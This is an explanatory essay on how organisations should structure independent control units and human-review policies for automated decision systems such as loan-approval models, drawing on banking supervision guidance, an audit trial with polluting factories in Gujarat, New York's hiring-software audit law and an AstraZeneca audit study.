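# Independent control units and human-AI interaction policies for automated decision systems

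## What the control unit and the interaction policy are

An *automated decision system* is software that makes a decision about a person or a transaction, or recommends one to a human who decides. Banks, employers and government offices use such systems in deciding who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. An organisation that relies on such a system needs a *control unit* and an *interaction policy* to govern its use. The control unit is a standing group inside the organisation that checks the system and is independent of the people who build it, run it or profit from it. The interaction policy is the set of written rules on what the system may decide alone, when people review or override it, and who answers for the result.

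How much software the definition covers depends on its last clause, about recommending. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) starts with self-learning systems that make judgements "with little or no human intervention", but later allows for systems that only make recommendations to a human operator, who then decides. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes a wider scope. The directive binds federal departments and covers any system that gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. The test is whether the software replaces or assists human judgement. Software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction meets this test, but software that applies a statutory age limit of 18 does not, because applying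 the limit never required judgement. The test applies regardless of technique, so systems that use hand-written rules can qualify as well as those that use machine learning.

The wide definition is the right one for designing controls. Under a narrow definition, an organisation could exempt its system from the rules by adding a clerk at the final step, even though someone ought to check whether that clerk ever changes anything.

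### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its automated decision system recommends granting or refusing each one. In 400 cases, it wrongly recommends either refusing someone who would have repaid or lending to someone who will not. The 1,000 applications on which the model is least certain account for 200 of these errors. A wrong decision of either kind costs €1,500.

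The lender employs *reviewers*, who look at recommendations one at a time and may accept or override each one. An *override* is a decision that differs from the system's recommendation. Each review takes 15 minutes and costs €15. In its interaction policy, the lender assumes that reviewers correct half of the wrong recommendations they see (a *catch rate* of 50%) and override 2% of the right ones (a *false-override rate* of 2%).

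A real lender would not know the figure of 400 so exactly, because an applicant it turns away never gets the chance to repay or default. The two rates are even less certain, because they are only assumptions until somebody tests the reviewers.

### Why each needs the other

Suppose the lender had a control unit but no policy, and the unit found in a month's files that reviewers had overturned thirty recommendations. Nobody could say whether that was too many or too few, because nobody had written down what the reviewers were meant to achieve. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines assurance as a statement meant to raise confidence about some matter "when compared to established criteria". Without criteria, the unit can offer only its opinion, and the managers it criticises will answer with their own. The law supplies some criteria, including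 tests of when human involvement counts as real, but no statute sets how many sound recommendations a lender's reviewers may overturn.

Suppose the lender has an interaction policy but no control unit. If the policy assumes that reviewers catch half of the wrong recommendations and they actually catch a tenth, nothing in the policy document will reveal the difference. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a follow-up to the earlier article with the same main title, cite research by McNamara and colleagues for the view that codes of conduct on their own do little to change how individuals behave. An interaction policy is more specific than a code of conduct, and the lender can have software enforce parts of it, for instance by holding back every decision in a certain class until a reviewer has signed. But the signature does not prove that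 the reviewer read the file, so someone with access to the files and no stake in the answer needs to check.

The case for a separate enforcement unit is that the managers who run the lending business also pay for the reviewers' time and want the loans to go out. These managers can do some of the enforcing, and they remain responsible for the risk either way. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites Arndorfer and Minto's 2015 diagnosis that, when profit and risk reduction conflicted in financial firms, the people taking the risks had incentives to choose profit.

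### Four activities, and two senses of supervision

"Oversight" is a loose word, and organisations use it for at least four jobs that different people do with different powers.

| Activity | Who does it | What they examine | What they can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a case | A reviewer | One application and the recommendation on it | Override the recommendation |
| Controlling the system | The control unit | The whole run of recommendations, overrides and errors | Have the system changed, restricted or stopped |
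| Internal audit | A separate function that reports to the board | Whether the control unit and the other controls work | Report to management and the board |
| External audit | An outside auditor | Whatever the law or the client requires | Report to those who required the audit |

People most often confuse the top two rows. Suppose the lender's system begins to misread the income field for self-employed applicants. Each reviewer sees a few odd cases a week and overrides some of them. Even if every override is correct, nobody learns that the system has a fault, because finding it requires someone to look at all the cases together. An organisation that is asked how it controls its system therefore doesn't answer the question by pointing to its reviewers.

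Internal audit also has a different job from the control unit. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which advises American banks on controlling their statistical models, internal audit would assess whether the bank's testing is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, but would generally not repeat the tests. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) ranks outside auditors as more independent than internal audit.

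In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a sharper distinction between "control" and "oversight", which they complain that laws and standards use interchangeably. They define control as operational work done before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. By these definitions, a reviewer who sees an application before the lender's letter goes out is exercising control over that one case. If the same reviewer hears an appeal a month later, that is oversight, as are both kinds of audit.

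The control unit exercises both oversight, as when it studies last month's errors, and control, as when it halts the system. Manheim and Homewood insist that oversight is of limited use without control, since oversight meant to prevent harm eventually requires it. A team that attacks a system before launch and finds a flaw has prevented nothing until somebody changes the system or keeps it off the market. A unit that can only write reports is therefore an oversight unit, whatever its name. That may be enough where the organisation can easily undo a mistake. Banks, as Manheim and Homewood note, sometimes catch a fraudulent payment late and still reverse it. A lender can reopen a refusal if the applicant complains, though not every applicant will, and a loan already paid out and spent is much harder to recover.

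The line between the two is not always clear, as Manheim and Homewood acknowledge. They give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector can be described as overseeing a separate machine, or as a control inside a single system that includes the machine. They leave the choice to management but deny that it is only a matter of wording. The choice affects what the lender's control unit tests. If the lender treats its reviewers as a separate safeguard, the unit may test the model thoroughly and simply assume that the reviewers are effective. If it treats the model and reviewers as one system, the unit has to test the decisions that come out after review. The second description is the better one to work from, because those decisions are what reach the applicant. It also fits Manheim and Homewood's warning that the mere presence of a human in the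 loop does not show that anybody meaningfully supervises the system. The organisation has to say which risk the human is there to address and how that safeguard could fail.

### The three lines

Most large organisations sort such roles using the Three Lines Model, which the IIA set out in its 2020 position paper. The first line provides the product or service and manages the risks that come with it. The second line gives the first line specialist help with risk, and monitors and challenges how it manages risk. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of how well the other two work. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the scheme to organisations that provide AI. The first line is the department that develops and operates the system, the second is the risk management department that checks it, and the third is internal audit. At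 the lender, the model's developers and the loan department are the first line, and the control unit belongs to the second.

The IIA describes the lines as roles, and one team may hold roles in two of them. Second-line work feeds into management's decisions, so in the IIA's view those who do it are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. The definition of a control unit therefore requires independence only from those who build, run or profit from the system. How much more independence is worth having is a matter of degree. Internal audit is more independent because it answers to the board, takes no management decisions, and does not give assurance on any activity it was recently responsible for. If an internal audit department also served as the lender's control unit and ordered the system stopped, it would be unfit to judge whether that order was right.

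The IIA replaced its Three Lines Model paper in July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the revision keeps the core structure. In its *Statements of Position*, the IIA reaffirms that an audit chief who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards to protect the audit function's independence.

The scheme is widely used, but Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who had heard of the scheme said that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had adopted it, including 96% of those at financial institutions. The closest evidence on risk comes from research on internal audit alone, such as a survey at 37 multinational companies in Germany, in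 which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Perceived risk is a weak measure, and managers who have just been audited may be biased.

The critics Schuett reviews say that the scheme is costly, that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody responsible, and that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. The last criticism applies most directly to a control unit. If the loan department picks the files the unit reads, the unit can be expert, independent and diligent and still find nothing. The three lines are best seen as a sensible division of labour, but nobody has measured their effect.

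### Where the demand came from

Banks began controlling their models early because they had models before most others did. American supervisors issued guidance on this in 2011, and the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it in April 2026. The guidance's most useful idea for a control unit is *effective challenge*, which means criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a system changed. All three are necessary, so an expert analyst whom the head of lending can ignore does not provide effective challenge, and neither does a powerful committee that cannot understand the model's documentation.

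The guidance has limits as a template. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer, which the Government of Canada expressly counts as an automated decision system. It defines model risk by the financial harm that may result from using a model, so wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant would count only as lost business, if it counted at all.

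The idea that someone should check the work of those who do the checking comes from internal audit. According to Schuett, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, suggested something like the three lines model in 1999, but the model became widely popular only after the 2007–2008 financial crisis exposed how badly many firms managed risk.

Ethics-based auditing addresses the applicant's side. Mökander and colleagues define it as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a piece of software, a department or a person. The definition is this broad because, they argue, most serious errors in these systems stem from flawed requirements and comparatively few from faulty code. An auditor who reads only the lender's code could pass a model that perfectly meets a requirement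 nobody should have set.

Mökander and Axente then ask where in an organisation such an audit should intervene. They list eleven points of intervention, including codes of conduct, review committees, staff training, pay and promotion criteria, channels for whistleblowers, product development, and the monitoring of outputs. They observe that many of these already exist. The role of an audit is therefore to "inform, formalise, assess, and interlink" what is there, and it need not add a new layer of governance. Their entry on monitoring illustrates such a link. In it, they ask whether anything raises an alarm or intervenes when the system's decisions go beyond "a predefined tolerance span". An interaction policy sets that span, and a control unit acts on the alarm.

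The claim is probably right about most of the list, but it rests on argument, since Mökander and Axente neither propose nor test a particular procedure. They also set two conditions that limit it. Auditors must work independently of the regular chain of command, and an audit that uncovers a flaw may change nothing if the people at fault have more power than the people who found it. A lender can connect its complaints desk, training programme and risk committee, but if none of them is independent of the loan department and able to stop the system, it still has to create a body that is both.

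## Deciding where the control unit sits and who it answers to

Somebody will hire the head of the control unit, set the staff's pay, receive their reports and, if relations break down, dismiss them. If the head of lending does all of this, the unit is independent only as long as the head of lending allows it.

Say the lender's unit finds that the model misreads the income of self-employed applicants, and that fixing it would mean suspending those loans for six weeks. The head of lending has a quarterly target and doesn't want to suspend them. If the report goes to the head of lending first, it may go no further. If the head of lending can also dismiss the analyst who wrote it, the next analyst will write a milder one. Having the unit report to someone outside lending protects its findings from being buried, and allowing only the board to dismiss the unit's head guards against reprisal. The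 EU's capital requirements directive has a similar rule for banks, which may not remove their head of risk management without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role.

Pay and appointment matter before there is any report. An analyst whose bonus rises with the number of loans granted has a reason not to run tests that could produce unwelcome results, and a manager who picks the head of the unit can pick someone incurious. These faults are harder to detect afterwards than a suppressed report, which internal audit may still find, because a test that nobody ran leaves no results.

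### The three European arrangements

With its supervisor's approval, a bank in the EU may use its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold against its loans. A model that understates the risk lets the bank hold less capital, which gives the bank a reason to prefer it. A European Union (2022) regulation on credit models therefore sets out what supervisors must verify about the people who check those models. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, explains how it interprets these rules in the June 2026 version of its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026). Neither document binds an employer, or a lender that does not use such models, but both answer questions that any organisation with a control unit will face.

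An EU bank's "credit risk control unit" is responsible for designing or selecting the models and maintaining them, so despite its name, it is not independent of the people who build the system. The lender's control unit is closer to the separate *validation function*, which checks the models. Wherever the validators sit, they must be independent of the people who grant loans and of those who design the models. They must also report directly to senior management, which for the ECB means roughly the level below the executive board.

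The ECB recognises three ways to keep validators apart from developers.

| Arrangement | Which banks may use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Two units under different senior managers | Any bank; the ECB expects the most robust option from large and complex ones | Enough qualified staff; validators' pay does not depend on lending or on credit risk control |
| Two units under the same senior manager | Banks whose size and complexity make it adequate | The same, plus a process that makes senior management take findings into account, no undue influence on findings, timely repairs, and regular checks by internal audit that all this holds |
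| Separate staff within one unit | Small legal entities, and never a bank that regulators class as systemically important | All of the above, plus effective separation between the validators and their colleagues |

The closer validators sit to developers in the organisation, the more conditions apply. When the two groups answer to different senior managers, neither manager can settle a dispute alone, so somebody above them is likely to hear of it. A shared manager can settle it in one conversation, and the extra conditions are there to make that conversation visible to others. The ECB adds that two units with a shared manager must stay separate at every level below that person.

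Some of these conditions are hard to verify. "No undue influence" only restates the aim, and a report shaped by such influence would look normal. Supervisors have to infer whether the condition is met from written policies, committee minutes and interviews with staff. The ECB considers it best practice for the minutes to show board members debating and challenging the models. Inspectors can use these minutes as evidence, though minutes can be written to satisfy them.

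If the validators, the credit risk control unit and the business cannot agree, the ECB expects them to be able to escalate the dispute to the "management body", which in its guide means only the executive members of the board. An organisation that borrows the idea should decide whether it wants executives to have the final say. If they have promised shareholders growth, a committee of outside directors may be better placed to rule on a finding that would slow it.

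### Distance from lending and from internal audit

The EU is stricter about separating the credit risk control unit from the people who sell loans. The unit must be a distinct structure with a head who belongs to senior management. Its senior managers and those of the lending units must report to different members of the management body, and its staff's pay must not depend on lending. Smaller banks get no exception that would let the two units share a manager. The EU evidently considers pressure from sales a greater danger than loyalty among modellers. That seems right, since a modeller gains little by approving a colleague's work too easily.

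The same separation applies to people who override a model's rating of a retail borrower. They must not be responsible for granting the loan, and their pay must not depend on how much the bank lends. This rule covers ratings, not the final decision to lend, but the reasoning also applies to the lender's reviewers. A reviewer who earns a bonus for loans granted will find it easier to overturn a refusal than an approval.

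Internal audit is separate from all of these groups. At least once a year it must review the models, the credit risk control unit, the approval of loans and the validators, and it must not take part in operating the models. Under the regulation it reports directly to senior management, while the ECB expects it to report directly to the management body. The ECB's version is safer to copy, because auditors who report to senior management may be reporting on the same people who receive their reports. The ECB also expects internal audit to form its own opinion on whether the validators are independent of the credit risk control unit.

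### The American view

American supervisors have come to put less weight on the organisation chart. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made effective challenge a guiding principle of their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when critics are more separate from the developers and when pay and corporate culture support challenge. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the backing of higher management.

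The Federal Reserve and OCC also explained why a bank cannot leave criticism of a model to the managers who use it, even though they know the business and often complain. These managers are less likely to question a result that favours them, and they attend mostly to the parts of the model that affect their own measured performance or pay. The lender's loan department, for example, would soon protest if a model refused too many good applicants, but would have less reason to protest if it approved too many bad ones, particularly if the defaults came after the year's bonuses were paid.

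Even in 2011, supervisors let the people who develop or use a model help validate it. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a letter that passed the guidance on to banks in its district, validators should generally have no stake in whether a model passes, but developers and users may do some of the testing as long as an independent party reviews it critically and does further work.

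In April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and still calls for enough independence to maintain objectivity. Under it, however, the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". It drops SR 11-7's remarks on pay but still includes conflicts of interest among the things to consider when a bank assigns roles, giving the example of misaligned incentives between the reporting lines of developers and validators.

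This view has merit, because an inspector who looks only for separate reporting lines will pass a unit whose staff lack the skill to criticise a model. People who can find the flaws in a credit model are scarce, and a small bank may have only two. The EU and US positions are also closer than their wording suggests, since the EU demands qualified staff as well as separation and the US demands independence as well as rigour. The disagreement is about whether a board or supervisor can see rigour directly. If so, the unit's position is only a means to rigour, and each bank may as well choose its own. Otherwise, separation is a precaution against a lack of rigour that the board or supervisor would miss.

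SR 26-2 is also unenforceable and meant mainly for large banks. However, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies may still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice, and the guidance may be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. It leaves out generative AI (which produces text or other content) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks), so for these systems a bank has only the general advice to let its existing risk management guide it. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems, so more specific advice may follow.

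### A trial with polluting factories

The best evidence on whether rigorous audits can work without structural independence comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and send a report to the regulator. The system had plenty of safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports.

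But the plants chose their own auditors and paid them 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers assigned about half of them by lot to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
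- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

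Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For particulates, an air pollutant, they reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

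In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the estimated fall comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11.

The most telling result for a control unit is that audit firms working under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. A lack of skill therefore cannot explain the false reports. The same firms audited more rigorously when the plant could not choose or dismiss them and someone might check their figures.

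In Gujarat, the auditors' rigour depended on who hired them and how they were paid, which counts against treating rigour and structure as alternatives. The case also suggests that rigour is hard to judge from outside, since nobody could tell a false report from a true one by reading it. The regulator already suspected that the reports were worthless and hardly looked at them, but only a second set of measurements showed which ones were wrong. A bank that follows the American advice and judges its validators by the quality of their work will need to have some of that work repeated.

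The trial helps much less with choosing among the ECB's three arrangements. It never compared one manager with two, and it tested its four parts together, so Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a generous fee without repeat measurements leaves room for bribes, and repeat measurements do little if an auditor still wins business by being known as lenient.

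The comparison has other limits. The auditors were outside firms competing for clients, and a salaried analyst faces a different kind of pressure. Engineers can also measure a chimney again ten days later, but nobody can recheck a refused loan that way. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply in other sectors.

### Auditors of hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to the lender's business, because its auditors examine software that helps make decisions about people. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. Auditors are not independent if they helped develop or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or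 vendor may choose the auditor and pay the fee, as the factories did in Gujarat.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors who depend on a client for both their fee and their data have little power to insist on either.

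In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. The law gives employers wide discretion to decide that it does not cover their tool, so a missing report is not proof of a breach. Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, neither group of researchers repeated the auditors' tests, so the New York research cannot show how many of the published audits were wrong. It does give reason to doubt that a ban on obvious conflicts of interest is enough.

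### What the lender chooses

At the lender, the head of lending runs both the loan department and the model's developers. A chief risk officer, who has no lending targets, reports separately to the chief executive. The lender puts its control unit under the chief risk officer, which gives it the ECB's most robust arrangement without creating a new senior post. If the developers had also worked for the chief risk officer, they would have shared a manager with the unit, and the lender would have had to meet the longer list of conditions or move one of the two groups.

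The unit's staff get no bonus for loan volume or lending profit. Neither does the chief risk officer, because a manager with a profit bonus would have the same conflict of interest even if the staff were on flat salaries. Paying staff for each fault they find would also be a mistake, because it would encourage them to over-report. The evidence from Gujarat suggests paying for accuracy, with internal audit repeating a random fifth of the unit's tests. But I doubt that a handful of analysts produce enough findings in a year for an accuracy bonus to be fair.

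 The repeated tests are worth having even without the bonus.

The chief risk officer nominates the head of the unit, and the board's risk committee, made up of outside directors, approves the appointment. Only that committee may remove the head or cut the unit's budget during the year. The loan department has no say in the analysts' appraisals. An analyst who hopes for a better-paid job in lending still has a reason to go easy on the loan department, whatever the reporting line.

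The lender also sets a two-week deadline for disputes. If the head of lending and the head of the unit still disagree about a finding by then, the dispute goes to the risk committee. The deadline matters because errors continue while managers argue. The 400 wrong recommendations cost €600,000 a month if nobody corrects them, so a fault that causes a tenth of them costs about €28,000 a fortnight. The lender decides whether the unit has the power to stop the system in the meantime.

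Analysts who sit apart from the developers hear less about how the model works, and may spend weeks on a question that a developer could answer in a short conversation. The lender reduces this problem by hiring at least one person who has built credit models, and it bars anyone who joins from the development team from checking their own past work.

### What a small organisation can do

A lender with 1,000 applications a month and the same error rate would lose about €60,000 a month to wrong recommendations. A control unit that prevented a tenth of those losses would save only €6,000 a month, too little to pay for a team of analysts. For such a lender, the natural starting point is the ECB's option of separate staff within one unit, where one person checks what another has built. The ECB's conditions for this option assume that an internal audit function regularly tests the separation. A firm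 without one can ask an outside director or accountant to do it.

The firm can also save the independent reviewer's time by letting the developers run the routine tests, as the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco allowed. The reviewer then reads the results critically and runs a few more tests. One capable part-time reviewer can check a lot this way, provided the reviewer, not the developers, chooses the extra tests.

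Many small firms buy their models. The European Union bars a third party that helped develop a bank's model from validating it, although that party may help with tests that need data pooled from several banks. The third party must also give the validators the information they need. The Federal Reserve accepts validation by internal or outside parties, but warns that vendors may withhold code, data or methods. A buyer should therefore settle access to these in the contract, before paying the vendor.

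An organization that buys a model still needs someone on staff who understands it. Under SR 11-7, a small bank that relied on vendors might manage without its own model developers, but it still had to choose models that suited its size and business. The European Union is stricter about models of market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. A bank may outsource tools and IT systems, but its own risk control unit must carry out the key tasks and test whatever the bank has outsourced.

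If the firm hires an outside reviewer, the Gujarat case shows why the lending manager should have no role in the contract. The board should choose the reviewer, fix the fee in advance and commit to a term of several years that only the board can end early. It should be wary of very low quotes, because the Gujarat auditors who charged less than the measurements cost often did not take them. If the reviewer relies on AI to do the checking, the board should also ask whether that AI uses the same model as the system under review.

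Several small lenders could go further and pay into a common fund, which a trade association would use to pay reviewers it assigns by lot. This would come closest to what worked in Gujarat, though applying a result from factories to loans is a long extrapolation, and the lenders would have to agree on how to protect their applicants' data. The arrangement would be most useful to a firm whose owner also runs the lending. Everyone inside such a firm ultimately reports to the owner, so a reviewer is independent only if the owner can neither choose nor dismiss them.

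## Giving the unit its tasks, access and power to stop a system

The lender's control unit is well placed, reporting to a chief risk officer with no lending targets, but it has no assigned tasks yet. It needs a *mandate*, a document that states which files the loan department must hand over and which decisions must wait for the unit's signature. Without one, the analysts would depend on the loan department's goodwill to see files or hold up a decision. The board's risk committee approves the mandate, and the head of lending cannot amend it.

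### A year inside AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca's experience shows where such a document is likely to run into trouble. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit of its AI. AstraZeneca had more than 76,000 employees, and its business areas ran themselves. In November 2020 it published five ethical principles for data and AI. Its staff turned these into a compliance document, wrote a playbook for developers and set up a board to review high-risk uses. In late 2021 an outside professional services firm audited how far the business had adopted the principles.

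The researchers sat in on weekly meetings, including those where the auditors questioned staff. They read working documents and interviewed 18 people, some more than once, finding new interviewees through earlier ones. They took notes instead of making recordings, to put people at ease.

The main difficulties they found had little to do with AI and also arise with other company-wide rules, such as a common expenses policy. People disagreed about what the rules covered, business areas applied them unevenly, some staff had never heard of them, and results were hard to measure.

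The argument about scope was the most damaging. AstraZeneca's internal auditors feared that a narrow definition of AI would leave out risky systems, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would burden methods they had used safely for years. One manager insisted that the team did only large-scale analytics, not AI. AstraZeneca gave up on a definition and listed examples instead. The rules covered an automated test that sorted patients into the arms of a clinical trial, but not a routine statistical test during data analysis. This is similar to the Canadian government's approach, which considers how the software affects a decision.

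The examples helped managers classify an individual system but did not provide an inventory. The auditors therefore depended on the business areas to choose which projects to examine in depth.

Standards differed because people meant different things by risk. Research staff, who worked with patients and their data, thought first of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same checks for compliance with laws and rules across the business, but adapting the open-ended questions about how a system works to each part of it.

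Systems bought from vendors caused another problem. When the auditors asked how one system's training data was produced, a participant said they did not know and had tried and failed to get access to the data. If the rules only work for systems a company builds itself, its managers have a reason to give sensitive projects to a vendor.

Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any system behaved better after the audit, and the auditors examined no code, data sets or outputs. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, but this matters less because the study's useful findings are about what went badly. The study covers only one company, and a lender with a single important model will have less trouble agreeing on what to count.

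### The mandate, clause by clause

The lender's mandate follows a system from the day someone proposes it to the day the lender switches it off.

| Stage | What the unit may see | What it may block | Who can overrule it | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Contracts, software budgets and payments to vendors | Use of any unregistered system | Nobody, since the owner can simply register it | Owner, purpose, version, vendor |
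| Ranking by risk | The owner's proposed rank and reasons | A rank it thinks too low | Chief risk officer | Both ranks, with reasons |
| Checks before launch | Data, code and all test results | Launch, while evidence is missing | Chief risk officer | Every test, including failures |
| Approval | The complete file | Launch of a high-risk system | Risk committee | Signature, conditions, expiry date |
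| Monitoring | All recommendations, overrides and outcomes | Recommendations for an affected group of applicants | Risk committee | Times of the alert, the decision and the stop |
| Changes | Every change before it goes live | Any material change | Risk committee | Old and new versions, and why the change is material or not |
| Incidents | All files and staff involved | Restart after a stop | Risk committee | Cause, people affected, repair |
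| Retirement | Other software that still uses the system's output | Deletion of its records | Chief risk officer | Last day of use, location of the files |

The unit needs a register of the organisation's automated decision systems, because it cannot check a system it doesn't know about. American federal agencies' 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). If only the systems' owners fill in the register, it will miss whatever they don't think of as automated decisions, as the AstraZeneca manager's remark suggests. The lender's unit can therefore look for missing systems in the accounts, which will usually show a payment to a software vendor.

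Caputo's proposed "Model and System Dossier" is a good template for each entry. It would document a system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, all of which a control unit needs to know. Caputo designed it so that American courts could review decisions that agencies make with AI, but nobody has yet tried it there.

**Ranking by risk.** AstraZeneca ranked systems as low, medium or high risk by the kinds of harm they might do and how far they acted without human judgement. The lender ranks by harm alone, so that an owner cannot lower a system's rank by adding an untested human reviewer. The loan system ranks high, while software that sorts incoming post ranks low and needs only a register entry and a brief yearly check.

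Light treatment of the lowest tier matters because procedures accumulate. Caputo gives the example of a recent revision to the US government's limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years and a 200-page preamble to change one number. A unit that required that much work for every spreadsheet would soon have no time to review the loan model.

**Checks before launch.** The unit receives all the test results, good and bad, and picks some tests of its own. The launch can't go ahead while evidence is missing, so the loan department gains nothing by answering slowly. The unit has 20 working days from receiving a complete file to finish its checks. If it misses that deadline, the chief risk officer decides what happens next. Otherwise, the unit could stop a project without ever giving a reason.

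Involving the unit early can save money. Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that a bug can cost up to 15 times as much to fix in testing as in design. But analysts who help design a model will later be judging their own ideas. At the lender, the analysts may tell the developers what the model has to achieve and what evidence they will want, but they don't suggest how to build it.

**Approval.** Every approval of a high-risk system expires after at most a year. The loan department then has to ask for an extension and show that the system still works. If approvals did not expire, the unit would have to find a reason to reopen the case.

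The analysts monitor the system through their own read-only access to the full record of 10,000 recommendations a month, so they never depend on extracts from the loan department.

**Changes.** Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a rule that specifies when updating a system amounts to amending the rule the system applies. The lender needs a numerical threshold for this. Before any update, the developers run last month's 10,000 applications through the new version and compare its recommendations with those of the last version the unit approved. If more than 50 differ, the change is material and needs a new approval. If they compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each altered 40 recommendations could alter 400 without any approval. A new data source, a new purpose or a vendor's replacement of the underlying model is always material.

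**Incidents.** The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models, sets reporting deadlines worth copying in outline. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. These deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The first report may be incomplete as long as it records what is still unknown, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

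The lender's loan department has one working day to tell the unit about a suspected fault, on the same terms. The unit has power over restarts because the pressure to resume is strongest after a stop, when the repair may have been promised but not made.

**Retirement.** A model can keep influencing decisions after the lender switches it off. The debt collection team may still use its old scores, or the developers may train the next model on its decisions and pass on its mistakes. Applicants can also complain long after a refusal. The unit therefore keeps the model's last version and its records until the time limit for complaints and lawsuits has passed.

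### A veto or a duty to advise

Most of these powers would have little effect if the loan department could ignore them, but there are good reasons for a unit that only advises. People who approve a system share responsibility for it, so they may be slow to report its faults. Developers may get careless if they expect the unit to find their errors. The unit also hears much more about mistakes than about the harm caused by delays. Mökander and Floridi write that it is "often not possible to 'err on the safe side'". They point out that AstraZeneca trains AI to detect dangerous reactions to drugs, so excessive checks on such a system could themselves harm patients.

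The case for giving the unit a veto rests on what happens when nobody acts. If the unit can only advise, a manager who disagrees can launch the system and answer the memo later, whereas a veto requires the manager to persuade someone first. This matters most once a system is running and making errors.

Suppose the lender's unit suspects that the model's misreading of self-employed applicants' income causes a tenth of all errors, or 40 a month, at a cost of €60,000. Suppose also that the self-employed submit 800 of the 10,000 applications. The lender can keep offering these loans but switch off the recommendations for this group and have loan officers decide the 800 applications by hand. If each decision costs €15, the same as a review, this comes to €12,000 a month.

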